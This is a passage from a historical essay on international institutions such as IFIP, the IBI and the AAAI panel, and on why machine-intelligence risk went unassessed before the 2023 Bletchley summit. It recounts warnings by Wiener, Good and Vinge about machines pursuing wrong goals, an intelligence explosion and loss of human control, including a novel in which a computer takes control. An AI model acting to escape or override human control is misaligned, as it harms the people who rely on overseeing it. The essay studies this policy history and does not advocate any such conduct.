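The conference proceedings are a better test than the official aims, because participants could raise subjects that the aims left out. Kreps and Fletcher ran a textual analysis of the "Human Choice and Computers" series. Prominent words in the 1990 volume included privacy, ethics, environmental and power. Recurring themes across the later conferences included work, people, development and government. Kreps and Fletcher do not list loss of control over intelligent machines among the themes.

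Their method could miss a single paper on the subject, since it picks out words that many authors use. It is also weakest for the years that matter most here, because they analysed the full text only from the 1990 conference onwards and used the editors' introductions for 1974, 1979 and 1985. Someone may well have raised the danger at one of those meetings, but the editors do not seem to have treated it as a main concern.

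The early participants did talk about control in another sense. In the 1974 proceedings, the editors wrote that society should direct the use of computers and not be "the unwitting victim of the vagaries of technology". They worried about managers and markets imposing computers on people. Gotlieb's remark about rigid decision systems is closer to Wiener's argument, because a system that follows its rules but fails the people it serves has, in a sense, the wrong goal. But Gotlieb described a fault that an organisation could correct by changing the system, whereas Wiener feared that people might not be able to intervene in time.

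The clearest treatment came much later, in another chapter of Leslie and Kreps's volume. Jani Koskinen and colleagues, writing for the working group on social accountability, ask whether AI will bring a bright future or "ultimate doom". They cite the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), on the dangers of machines that outthink people, and say that some possible futures have "even existential" consequences. They say that work on these questions started at the committee's conference in Poznań in September 2018, forty-four years after Vienna.

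IFIP's current list of working groups for its AI committee includes one on AI governance and one on AI for global security. Neither was among the nine groups the committee had after a reorganisation in 2010.

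## The Intergovernmental Bureau for Informatics: governments without a research community

Governments had one international organisation of their own for computing, the Intergovernmental Bureau for Informatics (IBI) in Rome. It started in 1951 as a plan for a shared computer and later advised developing countries on computing policy. Unlike IFIP, it had states as members, and ministers and senior officials came to its largest conference. But only three industrial countries belonged at its height, so most of the world's computer researchers worked in non-member countries. It closed in 1988 with debts of $20 million.

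### A computer for the world to share

Passman (2005), a former UNESCO science official, writes in the memoir *UNESCO and Informatics* that in about 1950 informed people thought the world might need only a handful of computers. If so, it made sense for countries to share one. Pohle (2016), in *Information for All?*, traces the idea of sharing to a French proposal of May 1946. Her thesis is the fullest account of the IBI, partly because few others could have used its records. The archives went to UNESCO when the IBI closed, and about 90 per cent of them lay forgotten until 2010, when Pohle and UNESCO's chief archivist found them in a barred cellar room.

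UNESCO invited bids to host the centre in November 1949. The historian Herbert Bruderer's *In Pursuit of an International Computation Center in Europe* reports that institutes in Italy, the Netherlands, Switzerland and Denmark applied, all hoping for money. Denmark and Switzerland later withdrew. The American mathematician Herman Goldstine recommended Rome, but only as a service centre, without a research laboratory.

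Governments concluded a more ambitious convention in Paris on 6 December 1951. The Dutch government printed the text in the Tractatenblad as *Verdrag tot oprichting van een Internationaal Rekencentrum* (1952). The International Computation Centre was to give "equal importance" to doing research, training specialists, and providing advice and computing. Members would pay between $2,000 and $20,000 a year, depending on their share of UNESCO's budget, and could use some of the centre's services for free.

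The convention needed ten states to bring it into force. Ten had signed by January 1952, but all ten still had to ratify or accept it. Japan did so that June. In January 1957 the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe's *International Computation Centre* (1957) welcomed ratifications by Italy and Belgium and urged the other member governments to follow "forthwith". The convention came into force on 28 November 1961, according to Dodis' *Convention for the Establishment of the International Computation Center* (1951), an entry in a Swiss database of diplomatic documents.

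According to Pohle, the delay arose because the United States and Britain were building up their own national centres and saw no advantage in another, while many developing countries either did not yet see what computers could do for them or could not afford the dues. UNESCO had also chosen to make the centre a separate organisation with its own membership fees, a decision that later did the IBI a lot of harm.

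By 1961 the centre's original purpose had largely disappeared. The Italian institute that had bid to host it never received the money it expected, so Italy's national research council bought the institute a British Ferranti computer, which the institute inaugurated in December 1955. Italy therefore had its own large computer six years before the international centre legally existed. Bruderer calls the project "largely a failure". The centre became fully operational in 1964, with few members and a tiny budget, and by 1969 it had so little to do that it nearly closed.

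A country no longer needs a shared computer once it can buy its own, but sharing did work for organisations that already belonged together. In 1970 the UN General Assembly approved a separate computing centre in Geneva for UN agencies, which had sensitive data and expensive equipment. That centre, UNICC, still exists.

### Bernasconi's bureau for national policy

Fermín Bernasconi, the Argentine who ran the Rome centre, saved it between 1969 and 1974 by changing its purpose to promoting computing and understanding its impact on society. Its new name came from the French word *informatique*, which Philippe Dreyfus coined in 1962. "Informatics" covers how people use computers and how computers affect them, as well as the technical side. IBI (1985) dates the new name, structure and functions to a General Assembly meeting in Paris in December 1974. France and Spain, which had left in disappointment,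 had rejoined the year before.

Pohle counts the IBI among the first international institutions to encourage thinking about how computers affect society. An assessment of machine intelligence would have fitted this remit easily. But IBI officials thought of computing mainly as a way to end poverty. They believed it could let a poor country skip the industrial stage and become a society of efficiency and unlimited productivity.

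In its 1985 statement, the IBI set out a "doctrine". It argued that governments had to control the spread of computing because the efficient running of a state depended on it, and that developing countries in particular needed a supranational body to help them draw up policies. It warned that countries that neglected computing risked "losing their decision-making power and their countries". The IBI feared that governments would lose control to other states and foreign companies.

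Much of the IBI's work was practical. It sent experts to help Chile and Iraq write national computing plans, and advised governments on contracts for buying equipment. It opened regional training centres in Madrid in 1976, Mexico City in 1981 and Dakar in 1983, gave students fellowships, and paid for a committee that adapted Arabic script to computers. In a paper for UNIDO, the UN's industrial development agency, the IBI's director of technology described a planned satellite network that would let countries without good telephone lines reach foreign databases.

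This advice was useful to the countries that received it, but it was about using machines that already existed. The work did not require the IBI to follow research on what machines might do in twenty years, and the organisation had lost the research laboratory that the 1951 convention promised. WMO could rely on ICSU to bring in university scientists. The IBI seems to have had no comparable partner, although IFIP was an obvious candidate.

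### The Torremolinos conference of 1978

The IBI's largest event was a conference on national computing policies that it held with UNESCO in Torremolinos, Spain, from 28 August to 6 September 1978. The two organisations quarrelled while preparing it. The IBI considered itself the only competent body in informatics and denied that UNESCO had any expertise beyond education and scientific co-ordination. UNESCO thought itself better prepared to cover the whole subject. Each claimed the leading role in the preparatory meetings.

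Accounts differ on how many countries came. The official report, UNESCO's *Conférence intergouvernementale sur les stratégies et les politiques en informatique*, lists 267 delegates from 76 of UNESCO's member states, and only 25 of those states belonged to the IBI. The United States, the Soviet Union, China and Britain, which never joined the IBI, all took part in the ten-day conference.

The vice-presidents of the conference and its committees included Argentina's under-secretary for informatics, the director of Britain's Central Computer Agency and a Soviet deputy minister responsible for automation equipment. Most of the officials at Torremolinos were responsible for government computing, industry or planning. Few of them probably had much reason to follow AI research, whereas the weather service directors at WMO could follow climate science.

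They discussed training, buying technology, building national industries, computing's effects on society and culture, and data that crossed borders. Amadou-Mahtar M'Bow, the head of UNESCO, told them that access to computing was "synonymous with freedom". He also warned that if computing stayed in the hands of a few, it could become "a redoubtable instrument of power" and make a state's independence meaningless. His warning was about who would own computers, and it was probably the gravest about computing that so many governments had yet heard together.

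The conference adopted 44 recommendations, which Pohle finds very superficial compared with the research that working groups had done beforehand. The organisers still judged the conference a success, and IBI membership climbed in the following years to a peak of 43 states in 1985.

France, Italy and Spain were the only industrial countries among them. They paid nearly 90 per cent of the budget, while the other 40 members paid about a quarter of one per cent each. Japan, which had ratified the original convention in 1952, was no longer a member. Pohle writes that no other developed country ever showed interest in joining, and that Bernasconi apparently preferred to keep the main industrial powers at a distance and run an agency for developing countries. The choice may have suited his members, but the United States, Britain and Japan did much of the world's AI research, and the IBI would have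 had no official way to bring a finding to any of their governments.

### The conferences on data crossing borders

The IBI came closest to running an assessment in its work on "transborder data flow", the movement of computer-readable data between countries for processing, storage or use. By the late 1970s, companies were routinely sending records abroad to be processed, and governments worried about depending on foreign computers for information about their own countries. *Electronic Publishing and Information Flows*, an essay on disputes between Europe and the United States, mentions French unease about Americans using economic models to forecast trends in France.

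The IBI held a world conference on the subject in Rome in June 1980. Working groups analysed the problems in 1981, and in 1982 and 1983 the IBI surveyed the policies of governments, telephone authorities and multinational companies around the world. It described a second conference, held from 26 to 29 June 1984, as the culmination of this work. Speakers included the economist Karl Sauvant (1984), with *The Impact of Transborder Data Flows on International Trade and Investment*.

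This sequence of conference, working groups, survey and second conference looks a little like the path from the 1980 Villach meeting to the 1985 one. But the second Rome conference led mainly to proposals for more discussion. Participants suggested a "Committee of Reflection", a programme to make officials in developing countries aware of the issues, support for building networks, and a third conference. Three years later the IBI's members voted to close the organisation.

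### The quarrel over a new informatics order

In 1979 Bernasconi began planning a second conference on the model of Torremolinos, as a step towards what he called a "New International Informatics Order". The name echoed two campaigns of the 1970s, in which developing countries demanded fairer rules for the world economy and for news and mass media. Participants at an IBI meeting in 1981 issued the Declaration of Mexico, which linked computing to development and peace, but only 12 countries signed it. An IBI publication of 1982 warned that "there will be neither informatics development, nor informatics, nor humanity" unless the world shared out computing more equally.

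An intergovernmental body for computing once warned governments about the end of humanity, but the cause it feared was poor countries' lack of computers. The warning had little effect. Many governments, rich and poor, disliked the dominance of a few mostly American companies, but they saw computing as part of the existing arguments about trade and information and did not think it needed an "order" of its own.

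UNESCO had a particular reason to stay out. The United States was already attacking it over the media campaign, and Bernasconi's plan to help developing countries build their own computer industries threatened American sales. According to Pohle, the American government would work with the IBI only through UNESCO. UNESCO joined the preparations for the second conference only after the UN's Economic and Social Council asked UN agencies to help. In 1983 its General Conference dropped the idea and decided to strengthen UNESCO's own computing work.

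The IBI took a much more conciliatory approach that year, launching a programme to match developing countries' needs with rich countries' resources, but the change came too late.

### How the IBI closed

In 1984 UNESCO appointed a committee to prepare its own Intergovernmental Informatics Programme, which it launched in 1986. Officially the programme would complement the IBI, but UNESCO officials privately knew that it would compete, because it was open to all 159 UNESCO member states (Owolabi 1986, *The intergovernmental informatics programme*) and UNESCO funded it from its regular budget, whereas IBI members had to pay separate dues.

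A French scientist, André Danzin, became president of the UNESCO committee in 1984, and France gave notice that year of its withdrawal from the IBI. Under the 1951 convention, a withdrawal took effect a year after notice, which would explain why some accounts date the French departure to 1985. Spain had left by the end of 1986, and Italy also withdrew. Both gave large sums to the new programme instead. Some developing countries could not pay what they owed.

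At an extraordinary session in 1987, the members decided to dissolve the IBI, and it was dissolved in April 1988. UNESCO would not take on the IBI's 108 employees or $20 million of debts, and took over only the tasks that its own programme did not already cover. The IBI's General Assembly met for the last time on 28 and 29 November 1988 to deal with the liquidation. The IPCC held its first session the same month.

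Some people also claim that the United States forced the closure by putting pressure on Spain and Italy. They say American officials blamed the IBI for falling sales of equipment to developing countries, objected to its projects in Cuba and Nicaragua, and threatened Brazil with trade reprisals between 1986 and 1988, but they cite no evidence. American hostility to the IBI is well documented, so some pressure is plausible. But France gave notice first, and Pohle's account of the archives explains the withdrawals well enough without American pressure. The United States also left UNESCO at the end of 1984, which makes it an unlikely sponsor of UNESCO's rival programme.

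Passman, who had organised the Torremolinos conference for UNESCO, wrote that the IBI had "run out of momentum". He was hardly neutral, but the IBI's finances support his view. France had been paying mostly for services to other countries and lost little by leaving, whereas a government that left WMO would have put its own forecasts at risk.

### Privacy and human rights

Other governmental bodies took up particular effects of computers. In December 1968, more than five years before it called on WMO to study climate change, the UN General Assembly asked the Secretary-General to study how advances in science and technology affected human rights. The subjects included uses of electronics that might affect people's rights and the limits a democratic society should put on them. But the UN had no agency for computing, with its own scientists and budget, to keep working on these questions as WMO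 did for the weather.

Governments got much further on privacy. Several European countries passed differing data protection laws in the 1970s. *Electronic Publishing and Information Flows* explains that governments had to either bring these laws into line or restrict the movement of personal data. The OECD, whose members included the United States, Japan and most of western Europe, held a symposium in Vienna in September 1977 and published the proceedings in *Transborder data flows and the protection of privacy* (1979). It adopted non-binding privacy guidelines in September 1980, and the Council of Europe opened a binding convention for signature in January 1981. Both texts limit what organisations may do with personal records and give people a right to see and correct records about themselves.

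The governments that ignored the IBI were therefore willing to negotiate about computers in other forums. On privacy, they could inspect the databases, laws already in force conflicted, and companies wanted the conflict settled. Governments could agree without a scientific assessment because nobody disputed that the databases existed or that their owners could misuse them.

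## Why no international body took up machine-intelligence risk, and whether one would have helped before 2010

Unlike the officials who negotiated over privacy, Norbert Wiener, I. J. Good and the few others who warned about machine intelligence described machines that nobody had built, and they spoke mostly to other scientists. None of the best-known warnings went to an organisation that could commission an assessment and present it to governments.

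The most likely reason no international organisation sought out machine-intelligence risk is that most leading AI researchers were not worried about it. When 25 of them studied it in 2008 and 2009, they were sceptical and suggested telling the public that the danger was unlikely. An international body would probably have told governments much the same before 2010, though it might have noticed sooner when researchers began to change their minds.

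### The warnings and their audiences

Alan Turing, who helped to found computer science, raised the risk of machine intelligence on BBC radio in 1951. Wilks (2019) quotes him in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* as saying that a machine able to think might think more intelligently than people do, which he called a "new danger". He seemed more troubled by the blow to human pride than by physical harm. He thought that even if people could control the machines by switching off the power at the right moments, they would feel "greatly humbled".

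Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), tried to reach the public. In his autobiography, quoted in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2017), he describes his decision to turn from "the greatest secrecy" to "the greatest publicity" about the dangers of new technology. In a text reposted by Radical Notes as *The Dilemma of a Scientist in the Age of Cybernetics*, he considered the labour unions as a possible audience but found that their officials knew about pay disputes and working conditions and were unprepared for larger questions about the future of work.

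Norbert Wiener gave his best-known warning in Chicago on 27 December 1959, to a committee on science and human welfare at a meeting of the American Association for the Advancement of Science. *Science* published a version the following May. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) rejected the common belief that a machine can produce only what people have put into it. After 10 to 20 hours of practice, checkers programs could already beat the people who had written them. Wiener warned that people might understand what such a machine was doing only when it was too late to intervene, like a driver who reacts after the car has hit a wall.

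Wiener also worried that people would give machines the wrong goals. If the owner of a bottle factory programmed it for maximum output, the unsold bottles could bankrupt him before he realized he should have stopped. A military machine trained on war games might sacrifice the country to win on points if the rules of the game did not match what the country wanted. Wiener concluded that people who could not interfere with a machine once it had started had to give it exactly the goal they wanted, and "not merely a colorful imitation of it".

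Wiener ended by advising scientists to try hard to imagine where new techniques might lead and not to assume that faster was better. He did not ask for an inquiry, an organisation or a law. The Chicago committee existed to consider how science affected people, and it was about as close as any early warning came to having a scientific body that could take it up. But the committee belonged to one country's scientific association, and Wiener gave it nothing to take to a government.

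Good, a British statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, returned to the subject several times. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), a research report for IBM, he wrote that machines able to design better machines might bring either a utopia or "the extermination of the human race". *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962) came closer to asking for an international arrangement. He wanted there eventually to be only one such machine, "under the control of the United Nations", because several might come into conflict. It is hard to know how seriously he meant this, since the essay appeared in a collection of scientists' speculations and he added that American and Soviet machines might hold a summit by satellite and decide to merge.

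I. J. Good's fullest account, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), grew out of talks at a conference on biology and communication in Los Angeles and a meeting of electrical engineers. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that could far surpass every intellectual activity of any person. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design still better ones, and an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. People would never need to invent anything else, provided the machine was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

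Good wrote little more than that about control. He accepted that the human race might become redundant and that the machine's value to the world might turn out to be negative, but most of the essay is about how brains and networks of artificial neurons might store meaning. It opens with "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultra-intelligent machine," so an official who believed Good would have tried to build one quickly.

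Five years later, in *Some future social repercussions of computers*, Good (1970) suggested starting an association to deal with the dangers of ultraintelligent machines. He published the paper in the first issue of the *International Journal of Environmental Studies*, a year after ICSU had founded SCOPE to assess environmental hazards. Environmental scientists were then building something like the body he wanted, but his suggestion seems to have attracted almost no attention for forty years.

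The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge gave a much bleaker warning in 1993, at a symposium that the American space agency NASA helped to sponsor. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* he predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end soon afterwards. In *Technological Singularity*, another version of the essay, he complained that Good had not followed his own idea to its most disturbing consequences. Vinge argued that such a machine would no more be humanity's tool than people are the tools of rabbits or chimpanzees. NASA was a government agency, but assessing the dangers of computers was not its job.

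Much of the early thinking was in fiction. Good remarked in 1965 how curious it was that people so seldom discussed an intelligence explosion outside science fiction. The 1966 entry in Muehlhauser's (2012) timeline of ideas about the risk is a novel, D. F. Jones's *Colossus*, in which the superpowers race to build intelligent computers and one of the machines takes control.

### Testing the explanations against the climate case

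Computing had no equivalent of the daily exchange of weather readings, and some of the academics who worked with Auerbach to found IFIP doubted that it needed lasting co-operation. This helps to explain why computing had no WMO, but not why nobody assessed the danger. Sharing data made the climate institutions more durable, but assessing a risk requires much less. SCOPE studied nuclear winter without an observing network of its own, and UNEP's member states did not depend on UNEP for a daily service.

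Climate also had agencies that stood to gain from taking up the risk, since a warning about warming meant more monitoring, more research and perhaps a treaty for WMO and UNEP to administer. Ozone shows how early a willing agency can act. According to Franz, UNEP began producing internal reports on ozone depletion in 1975 and set up an ozone programme in 1977. Scientists did not announce the ozone hole until 1985, so UNEP acted while the hazard was still largely a prediction from chemistry.

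The IBI was the nearest equivalent in computing, and between 1969 and 1974 it badly needed a purpose. But its members were mostly developing countries that had joined to get more computers, and a warning would have been a reason to be wary of them. The lack of an interested agency is a good explanation for why there was no permanent body, but a weaker one for why there was no assessment at all, because academies and foundations paid for most of the nuclear winter study themselves.

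Unlike those studying machine intelligence, climate scientists also had a rising measurement and a calculation that different laboratories could repeat. Good tried to make a calculation, putting the cerebral cortex at about five billion neurons and expecting computers to work perhaps a million times faster than the brain. But nobody knew how much speed, or how many connections, intelligence required. In 1962 he guessed that ultraintelligent machines would arrive in 1978. By 1965 he said only that one was more likely than not before the end of the century. Wiener reported that friends in the field expected machines to play master-level chess within 10 to 25 years, but he declined to make a prediction of his own.

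Computing did have a measured trend. In 1965 the American engineer Gordon Moore pointed out that the number of components on a chip was doubling about every year, and chips kept improving quickly for decades. This trend was comparable to the Mauna Loa record of carbon dioxide, but computing had no counterpart to the estimate of how much warming a doubling of carbon dioxide would cause. That estimate, 1.5 to 4.5°C, was wide, but governments could at least argue about the range.

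Experts have sometimes influenced governments without a measured trend to point to. Adler (1992), in *The emergence of cooperation*, argues that an American community of experts played a key part in creating nuclear arms control. There had been no nuclear war to learn from, so leaders' expectations depended on the experts' theories and abstract models. SCOPE also relied on models to study nuclear winter. But the warheads existed in both cases, and SCOPE's scientists could extrapolate from the smoke of smaller fires. AI's nearest equivalent to those fires was Wiener's checkers program, and nobody knew how to extrapolate from it to a machine that outthought people in general. The lack of an agreed way to calculate the danger therefore mattered more than the lack of observations.

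Defence agencies and computer companies paid for much of the early research on AI, and either might have preferred to keep it out of international control. The American mathematician Howard Campaigne discussed machines capable of "adaptive behavior" or "imagination" in *Time Is*, a paper that the US Defense Department has since released. Good wrote his 1959 report for IBM, and in his 1965 essay he thanked a typist at the Institute for Defense Analyses, which advised the American military.

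But weather science was international despite its military funding, and Good published his warnings openly. The nuclear winter study is even stronger evidence against this explanation, because American and Soviet scientists worked on it together even though its subject was the superpowers' own arsenals. Rivalry might well have prevented a treaty on machine intelligence, as each government wanted to be ahead, but it seems unlikely to have prevented an assessment by academies.

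The attitude of AI researchers explains more. Bert Bolin and Paul Crutzen were leading figures in the fields they warned about, whereas Good was a statistician and Vinge was better known for his novels. Some AI researchers did see the problem. *The Mind of the Machine* quotes Marvin Minsky, one of the field's founders, as writing that it was unreasonable to expect machines to become nearly as intelligent as people "and then stop". He left open whether people "could retain some sort of control". Someone of Minsky's standing might have got a study from ICSU by asking for one, but there is no sign that Minsky tried.

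Other experts dismissed or overlooked the idea. Good complained about B. V. Bowden, a British computer pioneer, who had said on television that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man because it was easier to make human brains in the usual way.

Under Gilbert White's three tests, the subject of a SCOPE project had to matter internationally, cross disciplines and attract first-rate scientists. Machine intelligence would have passed the first two, at least in the view of anyone who took Good seriously. It would probably have failed the third, and SCOPE would then have had nobody suitable to write the report.

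### Which parts of an epistemic community were missing

Climate had the kind of group that the American political scientist Peter Haas calls an "epistemic community", and machine intelligence lacked one. *Introduction* (Haas 1992), the opening essay of a special issue of the journal *International Organization*, defines an epistemic community as a network of professionals with recognised expertise and an authoritative claim to knowledge that policymakers need. Its members can come from different disciplines, but they share values, beliefs about causes, standards for judging evidence, and a policy project.

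Haas expects such communities to matter most when governments are uncertain. Officials who do not understand a technical problem look for people who can explain how it works and what each policy would probably do. The experts' influence lasts if they gain positions in national administrations and international secretariats. Bo Döös, for example, helped design the IPCC from inside an American government office.

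The table applies the four shared features, and access to officials, to both subjects.

| Feature | Climate scientists, about 1985 | People worried about machine intelligence, before 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Values | Societies should avoid serious harm from warming | Machines should serve people |
| Beliefs about causes | More greenhouse gas will warm the planet, within an agreed range | A few expected an intelligence explosion; most leading AI researchers doubted it |
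| Standards of evidence | Measurements and climate models that others could check | Arguments and analogies, with no agreed test |
| Policy project | Research, regular assessments and possibly a convention | None in common |
| Access to officials | Weather service directors, WMO and UNEP | A few personal contacts at most |

The lack of shared beliefs about causes was the biggest obstacle, because it is hard to agree on a policy for a danger whose existence is in dispute. Even Wiener and Good, who both took the danger seriously, disagreed about how fast to proceed. Wiener questioned whether people should rush to use new powers, while Good wanted an ultraintelligent machine as early as possible. Better access to officials would not have helped them much, since they had no common message to deliver.

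The idea of an epistemic community may make success look more predictable than it is. Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, writes that most research has looked narrowly at groups of scientists and at single cases, so it is hard to tell how many well-organised communities governments ignored. Haas himself accepts that power limits what experts can achieve. He cites a study of economic planning after the Second World War, which found that experts could agree only on matters removed from the main political fights. If AI researchers had formed such a community in 1980, governments might still have ignored it. But without one, it is hard to see who would have written an assessment, let alone argued for it.

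### The AAAI panel of 2008–09

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main society in the United States, eventually asked AI researchers what they thought about AI's long-term effects. Its president at the time, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research, commissioned the study in 2008 and chaired it with Bart Selman, a computer scientist at Cornell University.

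AAAI lists 25 panellists, including the two chairs. Almost all were AI researchers, among them Barbara Grosz, Andrew Ng and Sebastian Thrun. Most worked in the United States, and a few in Canada, Britain, Israel and Japan. Vinge and Good were not members, although AAAI cited their writings to explain why the subject needed attention. The panel's tasks included responding to concerns about losing control of intelligent machines and addressing both the "myths and potential realities" behind people's anxieties.

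The panellists split into three groups, which Horvitz (2014), in *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, describes as covering near-term opportunities and concerns, more speculative long-term outcomes, and legal and ethical problems. The panellists talked by email and telephone for several months, then met at Asilomar in California on 21 and 22 February 2009. AAAI's list of attendees includes nineteen of them.

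The chairs chose Asilomar partly because molecular biologists had met there in 1975 to discuss the risks of genetic engineering. They hoped for a report as clear as the biologists' had been, but thought the two situations otherwise differed. The biologists had suddenly gained a new ability and had recently paused some of their research, while AI had made steady progress that researchers openly called somewhat disappointing. The chairs attributed the timing of their study partly to growing public concern and a sense of urgency among people outside the field.

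*AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009) reported "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, a "coming singularity" and large-scale loss of control. The group on long-term outcomes suggested telling people outside the field about the "low likelihood of the radical outcomes" and explaining why scientists felt comfortable. It also wanted to draw attention to problems people could act on sooner.

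Panel members still agreed that more research on understanding and verifying the behaviour of complex systems would be valuable, and some wanted work to define "intelligence explosion" better and to study how likely different versions were. The group on shorter-term problems was more worried, and warned that criminals or hostile governments might one day use AI to make malicious software that learned about its victims and acted secretly. The chairs knew of nobody who had done so, but the panel recommended starting on defences before there was any evidence of it. This advice has proved much sounder than the reassurance about control.

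The panel treated the two dangers inconsistently. Nobody had seen an AI-driven cyberattack or an intelligence explosion, yet the panel wanted work to start on defences against the attack and told the public that the explosion was unlikely. The panellists could see how AI would make familiar cyberattacks worse, but they had no similar starting point for thinking about an intelligence explosion. The report gives no probability for an explosion and no argument for why it was unlikely. Its remarks about slow progress come closest to a reason, but slow progress in the past is weak evidence of whether machines could later speed up their own development.

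The panel also had a much easier job than SCOPE's scientists. The interim report describes discussions and a review of earlier writings, but no commissioned chapters or outside review. Everyone on the panel worked in AI or close to it, whereas the engineers and biologists at Villach had helped turn a scientific finding into advice for governments.

The panel's findings went mainly to other researchers. The panel had an hour at IJCAI's *Twenty-first International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence* (2009) in Pasadena on 15 July. The chairs published their interim report that August and said the final report had not yet appeared. A book on the singularity reprinted the interim report as *Interim Report from the Panel Chairs* (Horvitz and Selman, 2012), with a commentary that contrasted the singularity with climate change. The commentator saw no need for anyone to "cry in the wilderness",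 because more and more people would join the work, "mostly for happy reasons".

In *Intelligence Explosion*, Selman later wrote that the panel had seen no great urgency, and that the warnings had come from outside AI and seemed alarmist. Five years later, he wrote, a good fraction of AI researchers felt differently because progress appeared to be speeding up dramatically. The main reason he gave was that machine perception had finally started to work.

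### Would an earlier body have helped?

An intergovernmental panel was almost certainly not feasible before 2010. Agrawala thinks governments could not have created the IPCC before the scientists at Villach reached a consensus, and in 2009 the nearest thing to a consensus among AI researchers was that there was little to fear. A smaller assessment by academies, like SCOPE's, was more feasible. ICSU could have asked for one at any time after Good's essay, and the nuclear winter study shows that ICSU was willing to examine a hazard nobody had observed.

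An international assessment would probably have been reassuring. The evidence is one panel, whose members were mostly American, though more international than a national committee. It is good evidence for 2009, because an international organiser would have wanted many of the same people, but weaker for earlier decades. In the 1960s an assessment with Minsky and Good among its authors might have been quite alarming, and might also have given a date that soon proved wrong. If experts had told governments in 1965 to expect ultraintelligent machines by 2000, the next warning would have been harder to believe.

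An alarming report might have had little effect even if its forecast had been sound. In the 1970s, WMO experts told governments to expect warming, on much better evidence than anyone had about machine intelligence, and no government changed its policy. Governments might also have drawn the wrong lesson. Good told readers that the machine could be worth more than John Maynard Keynes, whom one economist had valued at 100 billion pounds, and in 1962 he imagined that the first two machines would be American and Soviet. A defence ministry could have read an official report like this as a reason to build one first. There is no direct evidence for this, but it is at least as plausible as an early agreement to be careful.

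A reassuring verdict from an international body could have done harm too. AAAI's interim report was easy to ignore. If the same scepticism had reached ministries with governments' approval, dissenters would have found it harder to get funding or a hearing. But climate science recovered quickly from the cautious American report of 1983, whose advice Thomas Malone abandoned at Villach two years later.

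The best argument for an early host is that Malone changed his mind partly because there was another meeting to attend. WMO, UNEP and ICSU brought scientists to Villach three times in five years, and the scientists told governments to act only at the third meeting. AAAI's panel met in person once. A body required to repeat the exercise every five years would have asked the question again in about 2014, when Selman noticed opinion shifting.

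It could also have done some of the work that the panel recommended. Good had used the term "intelligence explosion" in 1965, and in 2009 panellists still thought it needed a better definition. A host with modest funds could have paid a few people to define it, and to keep a record of what machines could do and how much computing power they needed. Nobody can say whether this would have produced anything as persuasive as Keeling's carbon dioxide measurements. But a long record would have cost little, and researchers could not have made all the observations later.

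The AAAI panel was sceptical, but it seems to have led to lasting work. Horvitz traces the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence to the panel. This long-running programme, based at Stanford University, was designed to revisit AI's effects over decades. It shows that a host for repeated studies could be created once someone was willing to do it, but it lacked the kind of channel to governments that WMO had.

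It is much less certain that a host founded in the 1970s or 1980s would have survived until it was needed. It would have had to justify its budget through long periods when AI disappointed its own researchers, and even the IBI, which worked on problems its members considered urgent, collapsed. A small committee inside ICSU would have had a better chance, because it could have relied on volunteer authors, as SCOPE did, and taken up other subjects in the meantime.

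If such a body had survived, most of the benefit would have come after 2010. Both of SCOPE's large assessments took about three years, so an assessment commissioned in 2014, when researchers' opinions were changing, could have reached governments in about 2017, seven years before the first international assessment appeared. This estimate assumes that the body still existed, its members noticed the change and governments were interested in the result. The last assumption is the most doubtful, since the systems that later caught ministers' attention did not exist in 2017.

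## The AI summits and the International AI Safety Report

Governments first tried to copy the IPCC for AI in December 2018, when Canada and France announced an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence. The panel became the Global Partnership on AI, which never produced a general assessment of the technology. In 2023, at a summit at Bletchley Park in England, governments commissioned the scientific review that developed into the International AI Safety Report. Independent experts write the report, and governments comment on the text but do not approve it.

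### The panel that became a partnership

Canada and France wanted a panel of experts to review AI research and keep governments informed, as the IPCC did for climate. Their list of subjects included privacy, trust, human rights and the future of work, so loss of control over machines would have been at most a minor topic. They sought support from the G7, a group of seven large, rich democracies. The United States refused at first, arguing that the panel would duplicate work at the OECD and might hold back innovation. It joined in May 2020, after the plan had changed, partly because it wanted to counter China's influence over the technology. Fourteen countries and the European Union launched the Global Partnership on AI that June.

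The main thing the Global Partnership on AI lost as it took shape was the assessment. Nobody had the job of regularly telling governments what the research as a whole showed. Working groups of experts instead ran projects on responsible AI, data governance, the future of work and commercial innovation. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) counts some of the resulting reports among the early efforts to build consensus on AI. The partnership also gave up on including every country. It was for those that accepted the OECD's principles on AI, and China never joined, whereas the Soviet Union chaired an IPCC working group from the start. In 2024 the partnership merged with the OECD's own work on AI.

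American officials had backed the IPCC in the 1980s partly because an assessment would delay a climate treaty. In 2019 nobody was pressing for a treaty on AI, so officials who disliked regulation did not have that reason to want a panel.

Ho and colleagues revived the idea in July 2023, proposing an intergovernmental Commission on Frontier AI and citing the IPCC as a precedent. They expected that the commission would have little research on advanced AI to assess and that governments would politicise its work. Ho's co-authors included researchers at Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who had helped to develop modern machine learning. Four months later Bengio was in charge of an assessment, though not an intergovernmental one.

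### Bletchley Park, November 2023

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) credits ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, with prompting an unprecedented wave of policy responses. Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister, invited governments, companies, researchers and civil society groups to Bletchley Park for 1 and 2 November 2023. About 150 people came, including the American vice-president, a Chinese vice-minister, the UN Secretary-General and the heads of the leading AI companies.

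The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration. It said that the most capable models had the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm", intentional or not. It named cybersecurity and biotechnology as particular concerns, along with the problem of keeping AI under control, which Norbert Wiener had raised in *Science* 63 years earlier.

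The declaration set no limits on what companies could build. Governments promised to co-operate on research and to meet again, and they backed a report on the state of the science, with Bengio as chair.

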